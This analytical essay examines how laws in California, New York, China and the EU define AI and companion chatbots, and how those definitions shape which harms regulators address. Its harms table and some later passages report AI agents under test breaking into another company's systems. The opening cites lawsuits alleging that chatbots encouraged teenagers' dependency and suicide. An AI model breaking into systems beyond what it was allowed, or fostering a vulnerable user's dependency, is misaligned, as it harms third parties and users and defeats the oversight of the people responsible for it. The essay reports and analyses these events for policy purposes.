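In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on the app Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had also died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. According to the law firm ZwillGen, such lawsuits claim that chatbots facilitated suicide, encouraged dependency or put engagement ahead of safety.

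New York passed an AI companion law in its 2025 budget, and California enacted its own, SB 243, on 13 October 2025. China's internet regulator published draft measures on "human-like" interactive services in December 2025. The draft addresses a wider range of concerns, including chatbot addiction, the protection of children and elderly people, and content that the government considers a threat to national security.

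| | New York | California's SB 243 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship | "Capable of meeting a user’s social needs" | Simulates a human personality and interacts emotionally with users |
| Must it remember the user? | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Must it ask emotional questions unprompted? | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
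| If a user mentions suicide | Follow a protocol that includes referral to crisis services | Follow a published protocol that includes referral to crisis services | A person takes over the conversation and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Reminders | Every three hours that the companion isn't human | Every three hours for minors, with advice to take a break | After two hours of continuous use |
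| Date | In force since November 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Published December 2025 |

The definition in the California Legislature's *CA SB243* also requires human-like responses and the ability to sustain a relationship across several conversations. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed an early draft that already had this wording. The bill's duties and exemptions changed more. Late amendments replaced outside audits with self-reporting and exempted smart speakers and video games. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, the bill lost some of its support because of these changes.

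A smart speaker is exempt only if it neither sustains a relationship nor tends to provoke emotional responses. A video game character is exempt only if it sticks to the game and can't discuss subjects such as self-harm. A talking toy that remembers a child's secrets could therefore count as a companion chatbot.

The Chinese draft would regulate product design most closely. Providers could not aim to replace users' social lives or make users dependent, and they could not offer elderly users a simulation of a relative. A service with a million registered users, or 100,000 active each month, would need a security assessment. The draft would also require a person to take over when a user threatens suicide. This may save lives, but providers would have to monitor very private conversations to detect such threats.

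### Do general assistants escape?

Adam Raine used a general assistant, not an app marketed as a companion. A legal definition of companion chatbots that excluded general assistants would therefore not cover one of the best-known cases.

Suppose a student who uses an AI assistant for algebra starts telling it every evening that she has no friends, and it answers kindly and remembers what she said the day before. Under California law, the assistant is probably a companion chatbot. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical support, and this one does more than that. Outside the exemptions, a chatbot's purpose doesn't determine whether it is a companion, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.

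In New York, the company has a good argument that the assistant isn't covered, because it designed a study aid, not a simulated relationship, and the assistant may never raise her feelings unless she does. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls California's definition "slightly broader" because it doesn't mention memory or unsolicited prompts. The difference looks larger for general assistants. The Chinese draft would probably cover the evening conversations if a court or regulator counted kind answers as emotional interaction.

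An advantage of New York's approach is that a company can avoid the law by removing the unprompted emotional questions, which helps users if those questions are what keeps lonely people talking. But users can also become dependent on a chatbot that only responds to their messages.

California's definition, by contrast, may be too broad. The lawyers VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter warn that it may make ordinary AI assistants a legal liability. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's "social needs", which is a vague phrase, and a company would find it difficult to prove that a fluent chatbot can't meet them. Users can also sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so a company can't safely ignore a doubtful case. Even so, the duties are fairly light, and a general assistant with millions of users ought to have a suicide protocol anyway, so the broader definition seems better.

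The European Parliament raised concerns about people's attachment to robots in 2017, but EU law does not define companion chatbots separately. The European Commission lists "AI social companions" with other chatbots, and since 2 August 2026 their providers have had to tell users that they are talking to a machine, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. The AI Act also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm, which could cover the most harmful companions. It has no equivalent of the American suicide protocols, so the provider of a companion that clearly states it is software may have no specific duty to respond when a user says she wants to die.

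## Did definitions decide which risks regulators saw?

In 2017 the European Parliament asked for special attention to children's emotional attachment to robots, but EU law still doesn't require a suicide protocol for companion chatbots. Parliament's definition of a "smart robot" may seem to explain this gap, because it required a physical body, which chatbots lack.

The strong version of the claim that definitions decide which risks regulators see is that regulators don't notice harms outside the definition. The weak version is that they notice these harms, but nobody gets a duty to prevent them, a budget for dealing with them or data on how often they happen.

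Records from the time can help tell the strong and weak versions apart. They should contain nothing about harms outside the definition if the strong version is right, but should mention those harms and propose little about them if the weak version is right.

### Six harms under five sets of rules

The table shows whether each text applies to a harm, whether a duty follows, and why. It reflects the legal position in early December 2026 and assumes that each harm happened where the law applies. The answers follow from the texts' wording and are not official rulings.

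| Harm | "Smart robot", European Parliament, 2017 | Automated decision, GDPR Article 22 | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 and SB 243 | Laws with no definition of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A care robot injures a resident | Applies, because it has a body; no duty, because the resolution was not binding | Does not apply; a clumsy movement is not a decision about someone | Applies if the robot uses AI; no high-risk duties before August 2028 | Neither applies; the robot is not a frontier model or a companion chatbot | Product liability applies; the producer must pay if a defect caused the injury |
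| A hiring tool rejects qualified women | Does not apply; no body | Applies if no person really decides; the employer must usually offer human review | Applies if the tool uses AI; hiring is high-risk, but the duties start in December 2027 | Neither applies; they deal with catastrophic risks and companionship | Equality law applies; the employer must not discriminate |
| A chatbot misinforms voters | Does not apply; no body | Does not apply; no decision about the voter | Applies; the provider must disclose that it is a machine, with further duties only if the model has systemic risk | SB 53 may cover the developer, but a wrong polling date is not a catastrophic risk | The Digital Services Act may apply; very large platforms must assess risks to elections |
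| A downloadable model helps an attacker | Does not apply; no body | Does not apply; no decision about a person | Applies if the model is general-purpose; a duty to reduce cyberattack risks follows only if it has systemic risk | SB 53 applies above 10²⁶ operations; the developer must publish a report on the model | Hacking law applies to the attacker; it gives the developer no duty |
| Agents under test break into another company | Does not apply; no body | Does not apply; no decision about a person | Disputed, because of the exclusion for testing; duties on systemic risk may follow | SB 53 applies above 10²⁶ operations, even before release; few incidents are reportable | Hacking law probably doesn't reach the developer, because no person intended the break-in |
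| A companion chatbot harms a teenager | Does not apply; no body | Does not apply; no decision about a person | Applies; the provider must disclose that it is a machine and must not exploit a child's age in ways likely to cause significant harm | SB 243 applies; the provider needs a suicide protocol and must remind minors to take breaks | Negligence or product liability law may apply; the parents can sue afterwards |

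Parliament's definition excludes five of the six harms. The AI Act's definition of an AI system covers most of them, but in early December 2026 the high-risk rules did not yet apply, and none of the Act's duties dealt directly with the injury or the biased hiring tool.

The voting example shows a different kind of gap, which comes from a system's intended purpose. The final act's high-risk list includes systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. A general chatbot that gives the wrong polling date by mistake isn't intended to do that, so the high-risk rules don't apply to it.

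Hardly anyone doubts that the escaped agents are AI. The dispute is partly about two other terms in the AI Act. The European Union (2024) defined "placing on the market" as first making a system or model available on the EU market, and "putting into service" as supplying a system for first use, or for the company's own use in the EU, "for its intended purpose". An unplanned break-in is hard to describe as an intended purpose.

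The table gives considerable support to the weak version, though the gap is often not in the definition of AI itself. The table can't test the strong version, because a law's wording doesn't show which risks its drafters had noticed.

### How researchers and policy documents define AI

In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) examined whether people who build AI define it differently from people who write policy about it. They sorted definitions using a scheme from a standard textbook. The scheme separates definitions that compare a machine with people, such as "the imitation of human intelligence", from those that compare it with an ideal, such as reasoning correctly or achieving a set goal. It also separates definitions about thinking from definitions about behaviour.

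The team surveyed 98 AI researchers in May 2019 and 86 in July, recruiting them mainly through mailing lists. In the first survey, 18 people wrote their own definition of AI, and 13 of them (72%) described an ideal. In the second, participants chose from four sample definitions, and 65% picked one that described an ideal.

The team read 40 policy documents from 2017 to 2019 with AI in the title. Of the definitions in them, 57% compared AI with human thought or behaviour. As a rough check, the team also searched for the word "human", which appeared in 62% of the policy definitions and 28% of the researchers' own.

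Krafft and colleagues worry that a definition based on human-like machines directs attention to hypothetical future systems and away from software already in use, such as cameras that read number plates. In their survey, 80% of researchers agreed that these cameras were AI, and 74% agreed that software that matches police photographs was. But earlier research on city governments found that officials did not count either as AI. If a city requires a report on every AI system it buys, and its staff think a plate reader is just a camera, they won't report it. This example is the study's best evidence for the strong version.

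The rest of the evidence is less direct. There were only 18 definitions, and the researchers who wrote them were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 88%. The two people who sorted the definitions initially agreed on only 56% of them and settled the rest by discussion. The second survey, which asked participants to choose a definition instead of writing one, makes the researchers' preference more believable.

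The documents are also weak evidence of regulators' views, because companies and campaign groups wrote some of them and the team did not interview policymakers. The team asked researchers which dangers were relevant to AI (83% agreed on oppression and discrimination, 42% on threats to humanity's existence), but had no comparable answers from officials. It therefore measured a difference in wording and inferred how that difference affected which risks regulators noticed.

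Two details count against that inference. A British parliamentary committee defined AI partly as software that simulates human behaviour, but did so in a 2018 report on a present-day subject, *Algorithms in decision-making*. And 15 of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

### Risks outside the definition that people noticed

The European Parliament's 2017 resolution is a good test because its definition was narrow. Besides discrimination and algorithmic decisions, its recitals discuss machines that choose business partners, negotiate terms, conclude contracts and decide whether to carry them out. Parliament thought such machines made the traditional rules on contracts inapplicable. This description nearly fits today's purchasing agents, which are only software. The 2016 draft had also mentioned a possible threat to human survival.

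The strong claim, that definitions decided which risks regulators saw, is therefore wrong about this Parliament. But a recital takes little effort to write, and mentioning a danger once is much less than monitoring it.

Better evidence comes from authorities that acted under laws with no definition of AI. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), the study that accompanied the proposed AI Act, noted that EU law did not yet define an AI system. It also cited several cases in which authorities or courts had already acted:

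- In 2018 a Finnish equality tribunal prohibited a credit company from using certain statistical methods to score people.
- In 2019 Sweden issued its first fine under the GDPR, over facial recognition in a school.
- A Dutch court found that SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, was not transparent and interfered unduly with private life.

The Finnish case is especially useful because it relied on equality law. Under the AI Act, a lender can argue that a simple statistical formula isn't AI. That argument doesn't help under equality law, because an unfair formula can discriminate whatever it is called. The Italian action against ChatGPT and the Chinese conviction over AlienChat, both of which Sun and colleagues discuss, also relied on laws that aren't about AI, covering personal data and obscenity respectively.

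A serious weakness of these older laws, though, is that somebody usually has to suspect the software first. The European Commission warned that people who suffered discrimination would probably not know an AI system had been involved. Even if they complained, the company might not have kept the records an investigator needed. Data protection law also put most of the responsibility on the organisation using a program, and often none on the firm that built it.

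A woman rejected by a hiring tool may assume that another candidate was better. Equality law covers her case, but the equality authority may never hear of it.

### What the EU's 2021 study missed

The European Commission called AI a "general-purpose technology" in the study. Economists use this phrase for inventions that spread through the whole economy, as steam engines did. The Commission meant AI in general, not a single product such as a language model that customers can use for almost anything.

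The Commission classified the risks of AI by intended use. It did not discuss models supplied without a fixed purpose in the chapter on the problems the law should solve or in the part on designing the risk categories. OpenAI had by then already described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, about a year earlier.

The Commission had noticed that models were getting bigger, but it mentioned the billions of parameters in advanced models only to argue that companies needed a large European market to stay competitive. It also understood much of the problem that such models create in a supply chain, warning that the developer may know little about how a product causes harm after release and that the user may be unable to correct a fault in the design.

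The method for finding high-risk systems is a better explanation for this omission than the definition of AI, because the Commission planned to build on the OECD's definition, which could cover a language model. Officials started with 132 examples of how people use AI, taken from a draft report by international standards bodies. They judged these by criteria that included how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect and whether people could avoid the system. A product has no obvious place on a list of uses if nobody has decided yet what it will be used for.

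The Commission also considered having each provider judge its own product against general criteria. It accepted that this might catch high-risk uses missing from its list, but rejected the idea because companies would face more uncertainty and higher costs. The Commission also meant the list to be short, and in its cost estimates it assumed that no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk.

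Seven months after the proposal omitted general-purpose systems, the Slovenian presidency wrote its exemption for them. By then EU governments had noticed these systems and were considering giving their developers almost no duties, as the weak version would predict.

### How missing duties lead to missing evidence

Over time, the weak version can become something like the strong one. If no legal duty covers a harm, nobody has to record it, and regulators later have little evidence that it needs attention.

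The 2021 study shows how this could happen. One of the European Commission's criteria for the high-risk list was whether a use had already caused harm or serious concern. But the Commission wrote that good evidence of harm was "scarce", partly because nobody had the means to monitor AI. It left brokering, taxation and emission controls off the list because it thought existing laws covered them well enough and saw too little evidence that AI had caused harm there.

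Suppose a tax office buys software that wrongly flags thousands of people for investigation. Because this use is not on the list, the provider does not have to register the system or report serious incidents. Officials may again find very little evidence about tax software when they next review the list.

The Commission planned some ways around this circularity. Concerns could count as well as proven harms, officials could add uses later, and supervised trials of new products might reveal dangers early. These measures should help more with risks that already worry someone than with risks that develop unnoticed.

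A definition can reduce the evidence about a risk even after lawmakers have recognised it, as New York City's hiring law did. Employers could decide that their own tools were outside the law, so they published few audits, and the city learned little from them about how common bias was.

A wide definition of AI can also limit national laws. The European Commission intended AI outside the high-risk category to be "shielded" from differing national rules, so that companies could sell the same product across the EU. A country worried about a use not on the high-risk list might then find it harder to pass its own law, because the product counted as AI. Uniform rules help trade, but the benefit depends on the EU updating its list quickly.

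### Public events, existing powers and experts

Even when a law's definition matches the risks its regulator watches, the definition may not be why the regulator watches them. Lawmakers often write a definition around a harm they have already noticed. If Calo was right about Nevada, for example, legislators read about Google's cars and then wrote a definition that described them.

Public events explain the timing of several laws better than earlier definitions do. The American companion chatbot laws followed the death of a 14-year-old and his mother's lawsuit. Parliament added rules for foundation models a few months after ChatGPT came out. The July 2026 break-in led the Commission to question OpenAI under an act that was already two years old, and the existing definitions affected which questions the Commission could ask.

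Events don't explain everything, however. Slovenia's clause on general-purpose systems came a year before ChatGPT.

Another explanation is the powers an institution already has, and the 2021 study contains good evidence for it. Parliament had suggested treating elections, financial trading and autonomous military systems as high-risk. The European Commission considered all three and left them out. It expected two other proposed laws to deal with elections, thought an existing regulation covered algorithmic trading, and saw military AI as a matter for the EU's foreign and security policy. It similarly left most robots without AI to product safety law. These decisions were deliberate, though some may have been mistakes. By relying on other laws for elections, for instance, the Commission in effect assumed that false information would spread mostly through online platforms and advertising, an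 assumption that does not fit well with a chatbot that answers one voter at a time.

Regulators can also use existing powers to learn about risks that a narrow definition leaves out. The American road safety agency, for example, collected crash reports on driver assistance that Nevada's law did not require.

Expert networks also influence which risks get attention. The Commission appointed a group of 52 experts in 2018 and drew on their ethics guidelines in its later proposals. In the United States, a group of researchers suggested the threshold of 10²⁶ operations three months before it appeared in an executive order. Expert influence is the hardest of these explanations to separate from the effect of definitions, because the same people often work on both risks and definitions. The Commission's group, for example, wrote both the ethics guidelines and a definition of AI.

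Events seem to be the best explanation for when lawmakers acted, and existing powers explain much of what they left to others. Definitions probably matter most later, when a company has to decide whether to audit a tool or report a failure.

### Data that would settle the question

A proper test would need incident records that were not collected under the law being studied, such as court files, news reports and insurance claims. Official reports alone would not be enough, because companies mostly report what the law requires.

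Researchers could then record, for each incident, whether the legal definition covered the system, whether anyone had a duty to prevent the harm, whether that duty had taken effect, and whether anyone had to report the incident. A separate team would record the regulator's response, including how soon it mentioned the problem, whether it opened a case, and how much staff time it spent.

A simple comparison of these results could still mislead. Suppose there are 100 incidents inside the definition and 100 outside it. The press covers 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. Regulators respond to 70% of the incidents in the press and 10% of the others, whatever the law covers. The totals would be:

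Inside: 0.7 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 58 responses

Outside: 0.7 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 22 responses

The definition would seem to make a large difference, even though regulators in this example respond only to press coverage. Researchers would have to compare incidents with similar coverage and harm.

Cases near the boundary of a legal definition would be the most informative. Researchers could compare models trained with slightly more and slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP, or New York hiring tools whose scores count slightly more than the interview and tools whose scores count the same as it. They could also study a change in a law's wording if the rules had been in force both before and after the change. Colorado's replacement of its 2024 law doesn't allow this comparison because the first version never took effect.

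Even very good records would leave out harms nobody had noticed, and those matter most for the strong version. To find them, researchers could choose hiring tools, chatbots and other products at random, whether or not the law covered them, and test them for serious faults. The strong version would start to look right if researchers found just as many faults in products outside the definition as in those inside it, but regulators' files contained almost none of the faults in the products outside it.

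## Why the wording changed, and who should control it

Lawmakers usually say they change a definition because the technology has changed. The drafting records partly support that explanation, but they also show bargaining and a lot of copying.

### The evidence for copying

The fullest evidence comes from the handbook by Cavello and colleagues. Its contributors compared influential definitions with the older texts they resembled, and the team interviewed legislative staff and other drafters. They found "striking repetition" in the wording, even in laws with very different goals. In their account, nearly every legal definition of AI belongs to one of four families:

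- *Artificial intelligence* comes from the American defence act of 2018. Later laws often adopt this definition unchanged, simply by citing it.
- *AI system* comes from the OECD's 2019 recommendation.
- *Automated decision system* comes from the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, which never passed but influenced bills in Washington State, Connecticut and California.
- *General-purpose AI* comes from the EU AI Act.

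Copied wording can have a different effect in a new law. A proposed ban on state AI regulation, which Congress dropped from President Trump's 2025 budget bill, took its approach to definitions from the Algorithmic Accountability Act. A broad definition in the Act would have made more companies check their software, but in the ban it would have blocked more state laws.

Copying is easiest to trace through a phrase that nobody has much reason to lobby for, such as the OECD definition's reference to the "environments" that an AI system can influence.

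| Text | Date | Environments | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD recommendation | May 2019 | "Real or virtual" | Human-defined |
| US National AI Initiative Act | January 2021 | "Real or virtual" | Human-defined |
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | "Real or virtual" | Human-defined |
| OECD, revised definition | November 2023 | "Physical or virtual" | Explicit or implicit |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | "Physical or virtual" | Explicit or implicit |
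| Colorado's first AI law | May 2024 | "Physical or virtual" | Explicit or implicit |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | "Physical or virtual" | Explicit or implicit |

The switch from "real" to "physical" makes almost no difference to what a law covers, so matching wording is useful as evidence of copying. Old wording also stays in use after it has been replaced. Presidents Biden and Trump put the 2021 act's definition into six executive orders between 2023 and 2025, and Trump's came after the OECD had abandoned that text. Citing an existing federal definition is convenient, but it is hard to see as a response to new technology.

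The OECD used the phrase to define an AI system, but California's SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, uses it to define an "artificial intelligence model" as "an engineered or machine-based system". This makes a model a kind of system, a confusion that Sun and colleagues trace to the OECD's changing texts. It probably does no harm in SB 53, because the duties depend on the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and any model trained with that much compute will fit that part of the definition anyway.

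The four families are less reliable as history than the word-for-word comparisons. Cavello and colleagues chose definitions that were influential, so they were bound to find many copies, and they don't say in their introduction how many drafters they interviewed. They also place Executive Order 14110 in the EU AI Act's family, although Biden signed it before EU negotiators had agreed on their definition. Self-supervised training appears in both texts and in the 2021 Stanford paper that introduced the term "foundation model", so the order and the Act may share an earlier source.

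A legislature that copies a definition may also be adopting one that industry lobbied for. Nathan Walker, who wrote the handbook's entry on the 2021 act, cites BSA, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2023, BSA recommended the OECD's definition in comments on a bill.

### Testing the technology explanation against dates

Slovenia's clause on general-purpose systems came a year before ChatGPT, the usual explanation for the EU's rules on general-purpose AI. Earlier advances in AI could still explain the clause, since GPT-3 already existed. The drafters of the 2022 Algorithmic Accountability Act, who also finished before ChatGPT's release, had early uses of generative AI in mind, according to B Cavello.

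The word "content" has a similar history. The European Commission's 2021 proposal already included it when the OECD added it in 2023. The OECD may have taken the word from the EU, though ChatGPT may explain the timing.

Compute thresholds fit the technology explanation better, because the American and EU numbers both date from 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. But this timing shows only that ChatGPT could have been a cause. Alarm about chatbots can explain why governments wanted rules for advanced models, but not why they set the thresholds in computing operations.

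### Bargaining over SB 53

Some changes happened too quickly for developments in AI to explain them. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September, amendments had narrowed California's bill "to address opposition concerns". One amendment raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. The committee had added the lower figure only two months earlier, in July, to avoid overburdening start-ups.

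The amendments also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They limited some kinds of "critical safety incident" to those that actually cause harm, which probably explains the narrow duty to report a stolen model.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributes the weaker text to lobbying by the technology industry. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill, three other business groups opposed it unless it was amended, and Anthropic supported it. But the committee's analysis doesn't link any amendment to a particular group. The July amendments also drew on the governor's expert group, according to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release from the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener.

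### The history that Colorado's task force heard

*Defining "AI"*, a slide presentation by the law professor Margot Kaminski for Colorado's AI task force, gives a simpler account of how legal definitions changed. They first targeted programming methods or a machine's autonomy and intelligence, then converged on the OECD's definition, which emphasizes outputs such as predictions. Lawmakers later added general-purpose AI, which was often "shoehorned in". Generative AI had surprised them, especially in the EU, because they had mostly been thinking of automated decision-makers.

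The dates don't quite fit this sequence. The OECD's first definition came two years before the EU's list of programming methods, and Slovenia's clause on general-purpose systems came two years before the revised OECD text on which definitions supposedly converged. The revised definition was public in November 2023, a month before the EU's deal, but Kaminski dates it to 2024, when the OECD formally adopted its updated recommendation. The later date makes it look as though the OECD copied the EU. Many governments belong to both, however, and may have worked on the two texts together.

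Kaminski's practical advice is sounder than her chronology. She told the task force that the right definition depends on the harm a law addresses, that broad definitions usually rely on other clauses to limit who has duties, and that matching other countries' wording is a policy choice. Colorado's 2026 switch from the OECD's wording to "automated decision-making technology" is consistent with her advice, although industry opposition and a lawsuit probably had more influence on the change.

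### Records that would separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would be full drafting files that include every version of a clause and the date, author and comments for each change. Researchers could compare the files with earlier laws, new products and dated records of what lobbyists asked for.

If drafters copied a definition, the drafting file should contain the older text, and the new clause may repeat its mistakes. If they bargained, the clause should move towards what a group wanted soon after it asked. If they were responding to technology, legislatures that had no contact should change their laws at about the same time but in different words.

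Many legislative records would probably support more than one explanation for a change in wording. SB 53 began with concern about advanced models, used the OECD's phrase, and ended with a revenue threshold five times as high as the one in its July version. Researchers could still find out which of these affected the range of companies covered, and the revenue threshold affects that range far more than the phrase does.

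### What *Loper Bright* changed

American federal courts gained more control over statutory definitions on 28 June 2024, when the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Since 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts had accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what such a statute means.

Suppose Congress requires audits of "AI systems", and an agency decides that the term includes the formula a bank uses to score borrowers. If the bank sues, a judge who thinks the bank's reading is better can now side with the bank. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, the judge would have had to accept the agency's reading if the term was ambiguous and that reading was reasonable.

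After the ruling, Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term, and courts must respect that choice within constitutional limits. But Congress can no longer leave a term vague and expect the agency's reading to prevail. Cavello and colleagues overstate this change when they conclude that lawmakers "can no longer confer this responsibility to executive agencies". The ruling also doesn't bind state courts when they interpret state laws such as SB 53.

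Copied wording has become riskier as a result. The 2021 federal definition doesn't mention generating content. Walker thinks it arguably covers generative AI anyway, because prediction underlies generation, but he accepts that people could misread it. If the question reached a federal court, the judge would have to answer it without deferring to an agency. Walker wants Congress to update the definition.

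### Ways to revise a definition

| Method | Speed | Legal certainty | Recorded use or failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature amends the statute | Often a year or more; eight months for the EU's 2026 amendments | High | The US definition of 2021 still has wording that the OECD replaced in 2023 |
| European Commission amends an annex or threshold | Months | High | The Commission has left the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, although it covers models that are no longer among the most advanced |
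| Regulator issues guidelines | Weeks or months | Low, because courts can disagree | The Commission published its guidelines on general-purpose models 15 days before the duties began |
| Agency writes a binding rule | Ten months for California's privacy agency | Fairly high, unless a court overturns it | The agency narrowed its definition after industry objected |
| Agency makes yearly recommendations | A year or more, because the legislature must still act | High, but the old text applies in the meantime | California's first report under SB 53 is due by 1 January 2027 |
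| Court interprets the existing words | Years | Low before a final ruling, high afterwards | The *SCHUFA* judgment on "solely" automated decisions came five and a half years after the GDPR began to apply |

Letting the European Commission change the AI Act's binding compute threshold is attractive because it avoids reopening the whole Act. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a change, and they can extend that period by another three. But the Commission has to be willing to use this power, and any change is likely to disappoint someone.

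Guidelines are quicker, but they can only interpret the words already in the law. In the handbook, Stan Adams points out that the Commission's guidelines don't explain "competently", although a model must perform tasks competently to count as general-purpose. He also questions the assumption that only competent models pose risks worth regulating, since human incompetence is often a reason for regulation. The Commission could explain the word in new guidelines, but removing it would require an amendment to the act.

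California's privacy agency had more freedom because it could write its own definition. Rashida Richardson, who wrote the handbook's entry on the agency's rules, says it tried to make the definition hard for companies to evade. The definition excluded calculators, spreadsheets and similar tools only if they did not replace human decision-making. Industry groups complained that the exceptions were conditional. The agency kept the condition but narrowed the main definition, so giving the job to an agency did not remove the pressure from lobbyists.

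Courts can fix a definition without changing its wording, as the EU's Court of Justice did in *SCHUFA*, but they have to wait for a suitable case. Mark Dalton reports in the handbook that courts have not significantly interpreted the 2018 American definition. If legislatures followed Casey and Lemley and left more of these questions to judges, companies might wait years for an answer.

### California's yearly review

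SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). These reviews are meant to keep the law focused on models at the frontier and on developers with plenty of resources.

The department must aim for simple definitions that companies can apply before training starts and outsiders can check. These criteria favour compute and revenue over tests of a model's abilities, so the department will probably find it easier to recommend a new threshold than a better measure. SB 53 also requires it to align its recommendations with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes.

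Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change the definitions by regulation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the final law leaves any change to the legislature. A good argument for this is that the attorney general also enforces the law and could otherwise decide which companies are subject to its penalties.

The drawback of leaving changes to the legislature is delay. SB 53 was introduced in January 2025 and took almost a year to take effect. Suppose the department recommended a threshold equal to a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, and the legislature took a year to put it into force. If the largest runs grew fourfold in that time, the new threshold would start at only a fortieth of the compute used in the largest run.

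The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited public comments only until 1 June 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Commenters therefore could not discuss the break-in, but the department can still consider it because the law requires the department to assess recent evidence.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November, before the department's report, recommends baseline standards for "all AI companies", mandatory independent oversight and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. Taken literally, "all AI companies" covers far more firms than SB 53 does, so the legislature would again have to decide which firms should have duties.

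Changes to California's law could also create differences between states. SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. If California raised its compute threshold and New York did not, a company could be a frontier developer in New York but not in California.

The best arrangement would probably let the legislature choose the purpose and the kind of measure, and require an agency to update the threshold every year by a binding rule that the legislature could block. The EU lets the Commission change its threshold but sets no yearly deadline for doing so. California's Department of Technology does have a yearly deadline, but no power to change anything.
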